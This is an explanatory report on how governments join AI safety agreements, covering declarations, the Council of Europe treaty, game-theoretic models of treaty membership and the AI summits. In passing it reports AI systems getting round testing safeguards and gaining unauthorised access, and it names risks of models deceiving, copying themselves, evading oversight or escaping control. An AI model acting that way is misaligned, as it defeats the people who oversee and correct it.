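# Bringing more countries into AI safety agreements: the G7, the United Nations and bilateral channels

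## What it means for a country to join an AI safety agreement

An AI safety agreement is a shared commitment by governments to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023, these agreements have taken the form of summit declarations, a code of conduct for AI developers, United Nations resolutions, memoranda between government agencies, and one treaty. Much of the diplomacy since then has aimed to persuade more countries to join. Joining can mean anything from sending a minister to a meeting to accepting duties under international law, so a count of members means little unless the reader also knows what each country did to join.

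The most recent agreements concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments give similar reasons for acting on them together. An attacker in one country can use a model built in a second to break into computers in a third. A pathogen designed with a model's help would spread across borders. An AI system that escapes its operators' control could reach machines anywhere over the internet. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments had signed by 10 November, covers all of these risks, and its signatories conclude that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. The evidence for these risks is uneven. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders cited AI systems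 that had already got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but they cited no comparable case in biology.

### The forms an agreement can take

According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an agreement's title normally has no overriding legal effect, and the agreement is binding if the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. The forms of agreement can therefore be ranked only roughly from weakest to strongest.

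A political declaration sets out what governments believe and hope to do. States often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not mean to bind themselves, though there are exceptions, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, from the first AI safety summit, is non-binding.

A voluntary code describes good conduct for a particular set of organisations, which remain free to ignore it. The G7's code, part of the Hiroshima AI Process that the group began in May 2023, is for organisations that develop advanced AI. A government that supports the code is therefore mostly asking companies to follow it.

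A UN General Assembly resolution carries the authority of nearly every state, but it is only a recommendation except on the UN's own affairs. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe AI by consensus, without a vote, on 21 March 2024, and 123 countries co-sponsored it, according to *AI Diplomacy* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Resolutions can also set up new bodies and forums. In August 2025, the Assembly used one to set the terms for a Scientific Panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI governance that is open to all member states.

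A memorandum of understanding usually links two ministries or agencies and does not need parliamentary approval. Under the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), for example, the two departments name responsible officials within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180. They may exchange information on AI risks and tests, but not classified material, and neither has to spend anything extra. The memorandum "does not create any legally binding rights or obligations" (clause 12.1), and no court can hear a dispute about it. It therefore has no more legal force than a declaration, but it gives named officials tasks with deadlines.

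A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. The only general treaty on AI so far is the Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.) The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has large gaps for frontier models. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it would largely not apply to a frontier model still in training.

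The treaty's coverage of private companies is more disputed. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected that exemptions for most private-sector activity would limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemption" is perhaps a little strong, because Article 3 requires each party to address risks from private actors, though each party chooses how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

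Agreements with more legal force are not necessarily more useful against frontier risks. In the non-binding Paris text, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, but the binding treaty contains nothing as specific.

### Six acts that people call joining

Attending a meeting does not commit a government to anything. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the Paris meeting of 9 November 2026, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported, but the United States did not sign the resulting text. Attendance also tends to exceed membership, and news reports do not always distinguish between the two.

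Endorsing a text means publicly supporting it, which creates no legal duty. A president or prime minister can do it without consulting parliament. The number of endorsers can exceed the number of countries. The Call for Control had 22 names at its launch on 21 September 2026, but they represented only 20 countries, because two were Finnish and one was the President of the European Commission.

Signing has two meanings, which causes much confusion. A country that signs a political declaration is only endorsing it. Signing a treaty that requires ratification does not yet express consent to be bound, but it does have a modest legal effect. According to the United Nations guide, the signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

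A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, usually after approval at home. The Framework Convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories on 15 June 2026. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), only the European Union had ratified it as of September. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from states that are. If the fifth ratification came on 10 December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

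Part of the delay is ordinary parliamentary business, but Portfolio also points to a political reason for caution: entry into force would create a Conference of the Parties, a standing forum that could interpret the treaty and gradually raise expectations of its members. Signatories already enjoy the reputational benefit. Mujib Jimoh, the international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio follows, calls this "expressive hard law", because the treaty is binding in form but so far mostly a signal.

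A reporting requirement means a government must tell the others what it has done. Parties to the Framework Convention must report within two years of becoming parties and periodically after that, but states that have only signed it do not have to report.

No text described here requires a state to let outsiders inspect whether it is complying. Under Article 26 of the Framework Convention, each party sets up its own independent domestic oversight. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the international body he wants for AI to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. The statement he launched is more cautious. It calls on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could enable verification, meaning ways for others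 to check that a commitment is being kept.

### The G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations

Four bodies come up constantly in this diplomacy, and they differ in who belongs, how they decide and whether they can bind anyone.

- The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. It has no charter and no permanent secretariat. Leaders publish what all of them can accept, and nothing they publish is law.
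- The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. China, India and Brazil belong, which makes it far more representative than the G7. It too works by consensus and has no legal power.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had 38 members in 2025. Its council normally acts by agreement of all members. It can adopt decisions that bind them, but its AI Principles of 2019 are a recommendation, which does not.
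- The United Nations has 193 member states. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, where important questions need two-thirds of those voting and others a simple majority. The 15-member Security Council can impose binding duties on every state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China are both permanent members, so neither can be bound this way against its will.

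The diplomats involved recognise a trade-off between including every country and staying focused. In the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, Secretary-General António Guterres presented universality as the UN's particular strength, with every country having "a seat at the table of AI". Støre wants the UN to consider a new institution, but he has also called the UN a big organisation and said that the G7 and G20 are somewhat more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

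### Breadth, depth and coverage

Breadth is how many countries have joined an agreement. It is the number that press releases lead with, and the easiest to raise.

Coverage is the share of frontier AI development that takes place under governments that have joined. To calculate it, one gives each state its share of world frontier development and adds up the shares of the members. Suppose there are 20 states, two of which host 49% of frontier development each, while the other 18 host 2% between them. If the 18 sign and the two do not, breadth is 18/20, or 90%, and coverage is 2%. If only the two sign, breadth falls to 10% and coverage rises to 98%. (Real shares are harder to pin down, because the answer depends on whether one counts computing power, spending or finished models.)

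The example is only slightly simplified. When BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared in November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed the Paris text, but the governments of the United States and China, the two countries leading in AI, had not. The company signatures apply to some of the models that the missing governments would have brought in, but they do not add to coverage as defined here, because if a company changes its mind, no government is committed to holding it to its pledge.

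Depth is how much an agreement requires members to do that they would not have done anyway. A government that already runs an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and then promises to run one has accepted a commitment with no depth, even if the promise is in a treaty. Depth is the hardest of these to measure because it depends on what a government would have done without the agreement, which the text doesn't show.

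### One country's record: Canada

Canada has joined almost every kind of agreement. As a G7 member, it backed the Hiroshima principles and code in December 2023. This created no legal duty and probably little new work, since Canada has its own voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure*, 2025). In 2024, Canada and the rest of the G7 co-sponsored the General Assembly's March resolution and a July resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, both of which are recommendations.

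Canada signed the Framework Convention on 11 February 2025. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported 13 signatories that day. From then on Canada had to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it did not have to pass a law, set up an oversight body or file a report. It also did not have to decide how it would treat private companies, because states may put off that choice until they ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows no declaration from Canada.

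Canada made agreements more frequently in 2026. It concluded the memorandum with Australia in March, and on 8 July its AI safety institute signed another with its Korean counterpart on sharing test methods and supporting common standards (Canada NewsWire, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). A partner that wants to leave the Australian memorandum is asked to give six months' notice, while leaving the binding treaty takes about four months at most. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney endorsed the Call for Control, which placed no obligations on Canada.

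The Paris text followed in November. In it, policy makers commit, among other things, to offer whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. This text too is non-binding. The French and Dutch governments' copies call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification, possibly because Ottawa posted an earlier draft.

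Three years of joining agreements thus left Canada with only one legal duty, which is a duty not to do something. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris text, but he told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Still, Canada opened an AI safety institute and, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, committed $1 million to a British-led research programme on AI alignment, though no treaty required it to do either. One country's record cannot show whether the non-binding texts encouraged this work or Canada would have done it anyway, in which case the texts had little depth.

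The table lists the main agreements by date, with the latest count of members where one is available.

| Date | Agreement | Form | Who has joined | Legal duty on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 to Feb 2026 | Summit texts from Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi | Political declarations | Varies by summit | None |
| Dec 2023 | Hiroshima AI Process principles and code | Voluntary code | The G7; other supporters through its Friends Group since May 2024 | None |
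| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | General Assembly resolution | Adopted by consensus; 123 co-sponsors (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) | None |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | General Assembly resolution | Adopted by consensus; 145 co-sponsors (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) | None |
| Sept 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Treaty, not in force in Sept 2026 | 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe); one ratification by Sept 2026 (Portfolio) | Signatories must not defeat its purpose; full duties for parties once in force |
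| Aug 2025 | Terms for the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Adopted by consensus | None |
| Mar 2026 | Australia–Canada memorandum | Memorandum between departments | Two departments | None |
| Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Political declaration | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 Sept (President of the Republic of Finland) | None |
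| Nov 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Political declaration, also signed by companies | Six states on 9 Nov (Prime Minister of Canada); nine on 10 Nov (Government of the Netherlands) | None |

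## Why more members can mean weaker commitments

Most of the agreements in the table above place no legal duty on the states that joined them. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether agreements usually have to give up binding duties to attract many members. Their examples come from pollution, fishing, trade and arms control, but the problem looks much the same for AI. A state that restrains its developers bears the burden itself, while every state benefits from the added safety.

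### How many states will stay in

No authority can force a state to join a treaty or stop it from leaving. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many states such a treaty can include.

In the simplest version, there are N identical states, and each either adopts a safety measure or does not. A state that adopts gives up c, and every state, including that one, gains b. If z states adopt, each of them ends up with bz − c, and each of the others gets bz. If b is less than c, a state that adopts alone loses. If c is also less than Nb, every state gains when all of them adopt. This is a prisoners' dilemma with many players. Each state does better by not adopting, whatever the others do, but when none adopts, all are worse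 off than if all had adopted.

Now let the states write a treaty. Each decides whether to join, then the members decide together whether to adopt, and outsiders decide alone. Barrett assumes that members always keep their word, so nobody cheats. The answer comes from working backwards:

- Outsiders never adopt, because b is less than c.
- If there are k members and all of them adopt, each gets bk − c. That is worth doing only if k is at least c/b. Call the smallest whole number that meets this condition k\*. (Barrett requires a strict gain, which changes the answer only when c/b is itself a whole number.)
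- With exactly k\* members, a state that leaves brings the group below the size at which adopting pays. The rest stop, and the leaver gets nothing. So nobody leaves.
- With k\* members or more, an outsider that joins gains b and pays c. So nobody else joins.
- With more than k\* members, a state that leaves saves c and loses only b, because the rest carry on without it. So members drift away until k\* remain.

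Take N = 20, b = 2 and c = 5. Then c/b is 2.5, and the treaty holds three states.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Who would change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | An outsider joins and gets 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | Nobody |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | A member leaves and gets 6 |
| 19 | 33 | 38 | A member leaves and gets 36 |
| 20 | 35 | – | A member leaves and gets 38 |

Two members would each lose 1 by adopting (2 × 2 − 5), so they don't adopt and get nothing. With a third member, each gains 1. A fourth state would get 3 by joining but gets 6 as an outsider, so it stays out. The stable treaty therefore has three members and produces a total of 105 across all twenty states, compared with 700 if every state joined.

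States deal with one another for decades, so Barrett also tested whether the threat of retaliation could hold all twenty together, and again found a limit of three. In a game that repeats forever, patient states can in principle sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop adopting if anyone defects. But diplomats can always renegotiate, so he also requires that the punishing states would not all prefer to forgive. In the scheme he uses, a state that has cheated makes amends by adopting for one period while everyone else holds back. With twenty states, the nineteen punishers would get 2 each in that period but 35 each by forgiving, so nobody would believe the threat. With only three states in the world, punishing brings 2 and forgiving brings 1, so the threat is credible.

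The result is more depressing when c rises from 5 to 39, which makes c/b 19.5. All twenty states now join, because the measure would leave its members worse off if only nineteen took part. But each state's net gain is only 1. In this model, a treaty can hold all the states only when they gain little from full membership.

Three countries also join in an example published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, where each of ten countries chooses how much pollution to cut instead of facing an all-or-nothing choice. Total benefits rise from 38,000 to 57,200, out of a possible 200,000. Three is not a general result, though, because the number depends on the assumed costs and benefits. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) argues that the consensus on small coalitions rests on particular worked examples, and that large coalitions are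 possible under other assumptions. The lesson that carries over is that once a treaty works without a state, that state has a reason to stay out.

### Three ways to get everyone in

The simplest way to attract more members is to ask for less. Halving the measure would not help here, because it would halve both b and c and leave c/b unchanged. Suppose instead that negotiators find a light version with b = 1 and c = 0.9. All twenty states would adopt it, and each would net 19.1, far more than any state gets under the three-member treaty. But because b now exceeds c, every state would have adopted the light version without a treaty. The agreement would have full membership and perfect compliance but no depth, in the sense defined earlier.

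Another way is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it. If the number is twenty, each state seems to face a choice between 35 and nothing. But if nineteen ratify and the last one refuses, the nineteen can drop the clause, go ahead and get 33 each, while the holdout gets 38. A holdout that expects this has no reason to ratify. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, and he infers that the clause usually helps states coordinate but does little to deter free riders. *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) models emissions treaties and finds that a higher quota brings deeper cuts if the treaty takes effect, but also makes it more likely that the treaty never does.

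The third way is to give members something that outsiders can't have. An outsider that joins gains b and pays c, so it loses c − b, which is 3 in the example. If members who adopt the measure also receive a private benefit worth 4, joining leaves a state better off by 1 however many others have joined. All twenty join and get 39 each, and a state that left would drop to 38. Anything above 3 will do, provided that it does not cost the other members more than it is worth. (What AI agreements could actually offer here, such as access to models or testing, is a separate matter.)

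A penalty for outsiders works the same way. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that this threat deterred states from staying out. Trade sanctions often aren't credible because they also hurt the countries that impose them. He thinks they were credible for ozone because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members, so it was in their own interest to carry out the threat. Members also paid poorer countries' costs of complying, which made the threat look fairer.

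Benefits of this sort often grow with membership, as access to a shared market does, and that brings back some of the difficulty. Suppose the private benefit is worth 0.5 for each other member. An agreement among three states is then still stable, because a fourth would get 4.5 inside and 6 outside. An agreement among twenty is also stable. The tipping point is seven members, after which each further state gains by joining. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) similarly conclude that tying trade to a problem like climate change at best turns it into a coordination problem, in which states will join if they expect enough others to. That is an improvement, but the agreement still has to get past the tipping point.

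### What a good compliance record can hide

In Barrett's model, states keep their promises and the difficulty is getting them to promise. An earlier argument starts from the promises themselves. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. Those scholars concluded that violations come mainly from vague texts, weak administrations and changing circumstances, and that help and openness work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues accept the observation and reject the conclusion. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

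1. States choose which treaties to make. A school orchestra that loses its rehearsals can still play with few mistakes if it switches to easier pieces, so counting mistakes won't reveal what the rehearsals were worth. In the same way, governments rarely spend years negotiating something they expect to break.
2. The temptation to cheat grows with depth, and it grows faster than the benefits of the treaty do. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.
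3. Treaties with little enforcement have mostly been shallow. SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, left room for their nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.
4. Where commitments did become deeper, enforcement grew with them. The World Trade Organization replaced a system in which either party to a dispute could block a ruling with one in which rulings take effect unless every member objects.

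If all this is right, we should expect high compliance whether or not states can keep demanding promises, so high compliance is weak evidence that they can. This applies to any compliance score, including those that researchers give the G7.

The third step is the most open to dispute. The treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40% look deep, yet they had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues respond that the treaties should be compared with what the Soviet Union would have done without them, and that the Soviet political system was disappearing. That reply is fair, but it also shows how much room there is to argue about depth, since a determined sceptic could explain away almost any successful treaty by supposing that its members had already changed their minds.

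Barrett objects to treating cheating on a treaty and staying out of it as the same problem. A party can usually escape its duties legally by giving notice and leaving. The worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member, so a treaty that can deter states from leaving can also deter them from cheating without further measures. In the twenty-state example, every member complies, but seventeen states never join, and better enforcement would not bring them in.

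Downs and colleagues discuss the number of members only near the end of their paper. They suggest that a group might do better by leaving out states that will often need to break the rules, because the others could then set and enforce a higher standard. They ask whether states must choose between breadth and depth, and say they do not know. People who cite the trade-off as an established law claim more than Downs and colleagues did.

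### Replies to the trade-off

One reply accepts the trade-off and proposes starting with a few committed states, agreeing on something demanding and admitting others later, as the six founders of the European Community did. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* gives this strategy some theoretical support, because a coalition in its model can begin small and become large. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that, for trade agreements, the trade-off appears when several states make their first agreement, because large groups want different things, but not in follow-up agreements. The strategy depends on latecomers eventually wanting to join, and in Barrett's model they don't unless the founders have built something worth having by then.

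Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that adding members does not always weaken commitments. It does so when every member has to adopt the same policy, as with a single currency, because a reluctant state then lowers the standard for everyone. Many treaties instead give their members different duties, and then there is no reason why letting a polluter make a modest cut should lead cleaner countries to pollute more.

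He gives an example with five states in which the broader treaty also brings deeper cuts. Without a treaty, four of the states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2. In a treaty among all five, the fifth cuts to 1.34, the state that proposes the treaty to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each, for a total of about 2.2. If the four exclude the fifth, it stays at 2, and the other three cut only to 0.33 each because they no longer get anything from the fifth in return. The total is then about 3.5.

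This is a good answer to the claim that reluctant members dilute a treaty, but it doesn't address Barrett's argument. In Gilligan's model, if any invited state refuses, no treaty takes effect and the bargaining continues, so a state can't refuse and then enjoy the others' restraint. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. It matters because, by his own numbers, the fifth state would be better off outside the four-state treaty than inside the five-state one.

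Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement wastes incentives by offering the same terms to states with very different compliance costs, while a set of two-party agreements can fit each state but requires many more negotiations. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that the simple trade-off between depth and participation is probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are.

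The last reply is that weak rules can harden as states get used to a norm, the means of checking it improve, and governments agree to what they would have refused at the start. Downs and colleagues describe two cases that point in opposite directions. Rules against dumping oil at sea had little success from 1954 to 1978, with tankers discharging three to thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then began to require special ballast tanks, which port inspectors could see, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became nearly perfect. In the Mediterranean, by contrast, governments reached consensus on pollution by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution got worse. So weak rules sometimes harden, but not just because time passes. The oil rules worked once regulators chose a duty that outsiders could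 check and attached a penalty to it, but that took 24 years, which is uncomfortably long for AI.

### Where AI differs from the model

The twenty states in the example are identical, but in reality a few states host nearly all frontier developers. Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, let countries differ in size. He found that size did not change a country's incentive to join, but a coalition of large countries achieved more than one of small countries. This is a reason to care more about how much frontier development an agreement covers than about how many countries join it.

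It also changes who bears the cost. Suppose two of the twenty states host all the developers, so that each bears ten times the original cost (50) and provides ten times the original benefit (20 to every state). If both adopt the measure, the eighteen other states gain 40 each and the two hosts lose 10 each. Recruiting all eighteen as members would do nothing for safety, but they could help by compensating the hosts. A little over 1 from each would cover the loss, though each would prefer the others to pay. The hosts may also be the states most exposed to an accident in their own laboratories, in which case they might adopt the measure alone and the treaty would be less necessary than it looks.

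The model also assumes that each adopter adds the same amount of safety. For some AI risks, the outcome may depend on the least careful developer. If one state loses control of a dangerous AI system, the other nineteen states' caution may do little good. In the extreme case, every state gets 40 if all twenty adopt and nothing otherwise. Free riding then disappears, because a state that drops out loses its own net gain of 35 along with everyone else's. Full membership is therefore stable, and a clause requiring all twenty to ratify becomes credible because the other nineteen would gain nothing by going ahead without the last. But it is also stable for no state to adopt, since no state wants to give up 5 for a safeguard that another state's carelessness will defeat. States would then need confidence in one another more than punishments, and a single holdout could demand large concessions before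 signing.

Real AI risk is probably somewhere between these cases. Fewer careless developers means fewer chances of disaster, so partial membership helps, though perhaps much less than the members' share of states, or even of AI development, would suggest. Competition also matters, because a state loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. Barrett notes in his 2000 article that when losses fall in this way, the situation need not be a prisoners' dilemma.

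States may also be less selfish than the model assumes. Kolstad reviews experiments in which people cooperate more than theory predicts. In one set of prisoners' dilemmas, cooperation rose from 15% to 70% as the reward for mutual cooperation went from 4 to 6. He warns that results about individuals need not hold for countries. When he added a concern for fairness and the common good to the treaty model, cooperation became rational in more situations, but the stable coalition became smaller because fewer members were enough to make acting worthwhile.

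### The Council of Europe convention as a test

The Framework Convention on AI, the only general AI treaty, illustrates the trade-off between wider membership and stronger commitments. Its negotiators wanted members from outside Europe. The United States pressed for a treaty that covered only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover private companies too. As a compromise, Article 3 lets each party choose how to address private actors.

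The looser text had attracted 21 signatures by June 2026. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the opening day in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The US signature matters most for coverage, and the United States would have been unlikely to sign a treaty that imposed uniform duties on its companies. This fits the trade-off but does not prove it, because nobody can observe who would have signed a stricter text. Article 3 also somewhat resembles Gilligan's solution, because it gave reluctant states flexibility while leaving Norway free to promise to cover companies. The exemptions for defence and national security, by contrast, lower the minimum for everyone.

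Ratification has gone much worse. Two years after the treaty opened for signature, only the European Union had ratified it, and it was not in force. It needs only five ratifications, so an ambitious participation clause can't explain the delay. Downs and colleagues would expect the EU to go first, since its AI Act already places binding duties on companies and the convention requires little more of it.

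Free riding explains less of the delay, because most of the convention's duties protect people within a party's own territory, so a state gains little by waiting for others to take them on. A better explanation may be that governments get the reputational credit when they sign, so ratifying brings them new duties and, so far, almost nothing else.

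## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Nobody can know how many states would have joined a stricter version of the Council of Europe convention, but the AI summits come closer to allowing that comparison. Governments met four times between November 2023 and February 2026 and published a declaration each time. Nineteen states have endorsed all four main texts. If wider membership goes with weaker commitments, the number of endorsers should have risen as the texts became less demanding.

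The table compares five official texts, because the Seoul summit produced two. They are the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the leaders' text from the same summit, *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), and the statements of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris and the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The counts cover only the countries on each text's own list. (The European Union endorsed all five.)

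| Text | Countries | US | China | Britain | India | Risks named | Testing, thresholds and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | 28, plus New Zealand from Oct 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation; "catastrophic" harm | Developers should test for safety and be open about their plans; no thresholds |
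| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Chemical and biological weapons; models that deceive people, copy themselves or evade oversight | Outside evaluations; shared testing guidelines; proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | Yes | No | None specifically | Shared evaluations and monitoring of incidents, as possibilities; no thresholds |
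| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Threats to information integrity | Further work on transparency; otherwise only notes earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi declaration, Feb 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None, beyond a voluntary library of tools and benchmarks |

Leaving aside the leaders' declaration, which came from a smaller meeting, the texts fit the expected trade-off between specificity and number of countries. The Seoul ministers' statement is the most specific and has the fewest countries, while the New Delhi declaration is the least demanding and has the most. But Seoul had only one country fewer than Bletchley, so the pattern is mostly due to a jump in the number of countries after 2024. Part of that jump reflects who attended. The Bletchley text lists the countries represented at the summit, so only those countries could have endorsed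 it on the day, whereas Paris drew participants from over 100 countries.

The United States and China both endorsed the declarations from Bletchley Park and New Delhi. Of the two, only the United States endorsed the Seoul declaration, and only China endorsed the Paris statement. Twice as many countries endorsed the Paris statement as the Bletchley declaration, but they did not include the country with the most frontier developers.

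The demands on states were also low from the start, so they could not fall much. No government promised in any of these texts to test a model, halt one or report to the others. The early declarations contain more than the later ones about what could go wrong and what developers should do about it, but even they cover this in very little depth.

### How China came to sign at Bletchley Park

Britain focused the first summit on the risks of frontier AI and invited China. The UK government's press release (2023) emphasised that it had convened the leading AI nations, including the United States and China. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported that Britain published the declaration on the opening day, so the governments must have settled most of it beforehand.

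Those talks were private, so one can only infer Beijing's reasons from what it signed. The declaration leaves each country to make policy according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It directs cooperation through existing international forums and welcomes help for developing countries, which China could support without giving anything up. A government that disliked Western ideas about regulation could sign without adopting any of them.

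Britain also kept the most sensitive subject, safety testing, out of the declaration. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. Neither China nor India was among them. Keeping testing separate probably made China's signature easier for both sides, since they did not have to discuss giving foreign governments access to Chinese developers' models or sharing Western test results with Beijing. The larger group that signed the declaration agreed that the danger existed, and this smaller, friendlier group began working out how to respond. The same ten countries and the EU later endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

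### What Seoul asked of states and of companies

The ministers in Seoul went further than anyone had at Bletchley by planning to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. However, the ministers recognised a duty to set up frameworks for managing risk only for models that are "commercially or publicly available", which left a sizeable gap because it excludes any model that a company uses only internally.

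China endorsed neither Seoul text. The thresholds in one may have deterred it, but the other, the leaders' declaration, has no thresholds and commits its endorsers to promoting "democratic values". Seoul is therefore weaker evidence for the trade-off than it first appears.

The demanding promises at Seoul came from companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 that agreed at the start, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, also signed, although its government had endorsed nothing at the summit. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, summarised what each company had agreed to do:

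- publish a safety framework that explains how it will measure the risks of its frontier models;
- set out the thresholds at which those risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and how it will stay below them;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds;
- release details of the thresholds before the summit in France.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the scientific report governments commissioned for the summits, welcomed the promise to halt models. The promise is stronger than any that governments made at the summits because it commits to halting models if a condition is met, while governments only planned to look for such a condition.

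The weakness is that each company writes its own framework and judges whether its models have crossed the thresholds in it. The companies agreed to consult governments and others about where to set those thresholds, but a company that sets them high enough can comply fully without changing anything. Good compliance with a shallow treaty likewise doesn't show that the treaty changed anyone's behavior.

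More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Paris summit opened three days later. Its statement contains none of the threshold proposals that the ministers had hoped to prepare, and its endorsers only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

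The Paris statement of February 2025 is mostly about access to AI, open models, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The first list of signatories had 58 countries, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later counted 61. The statement is unrelated to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which a much smaller group signed 21 months later.

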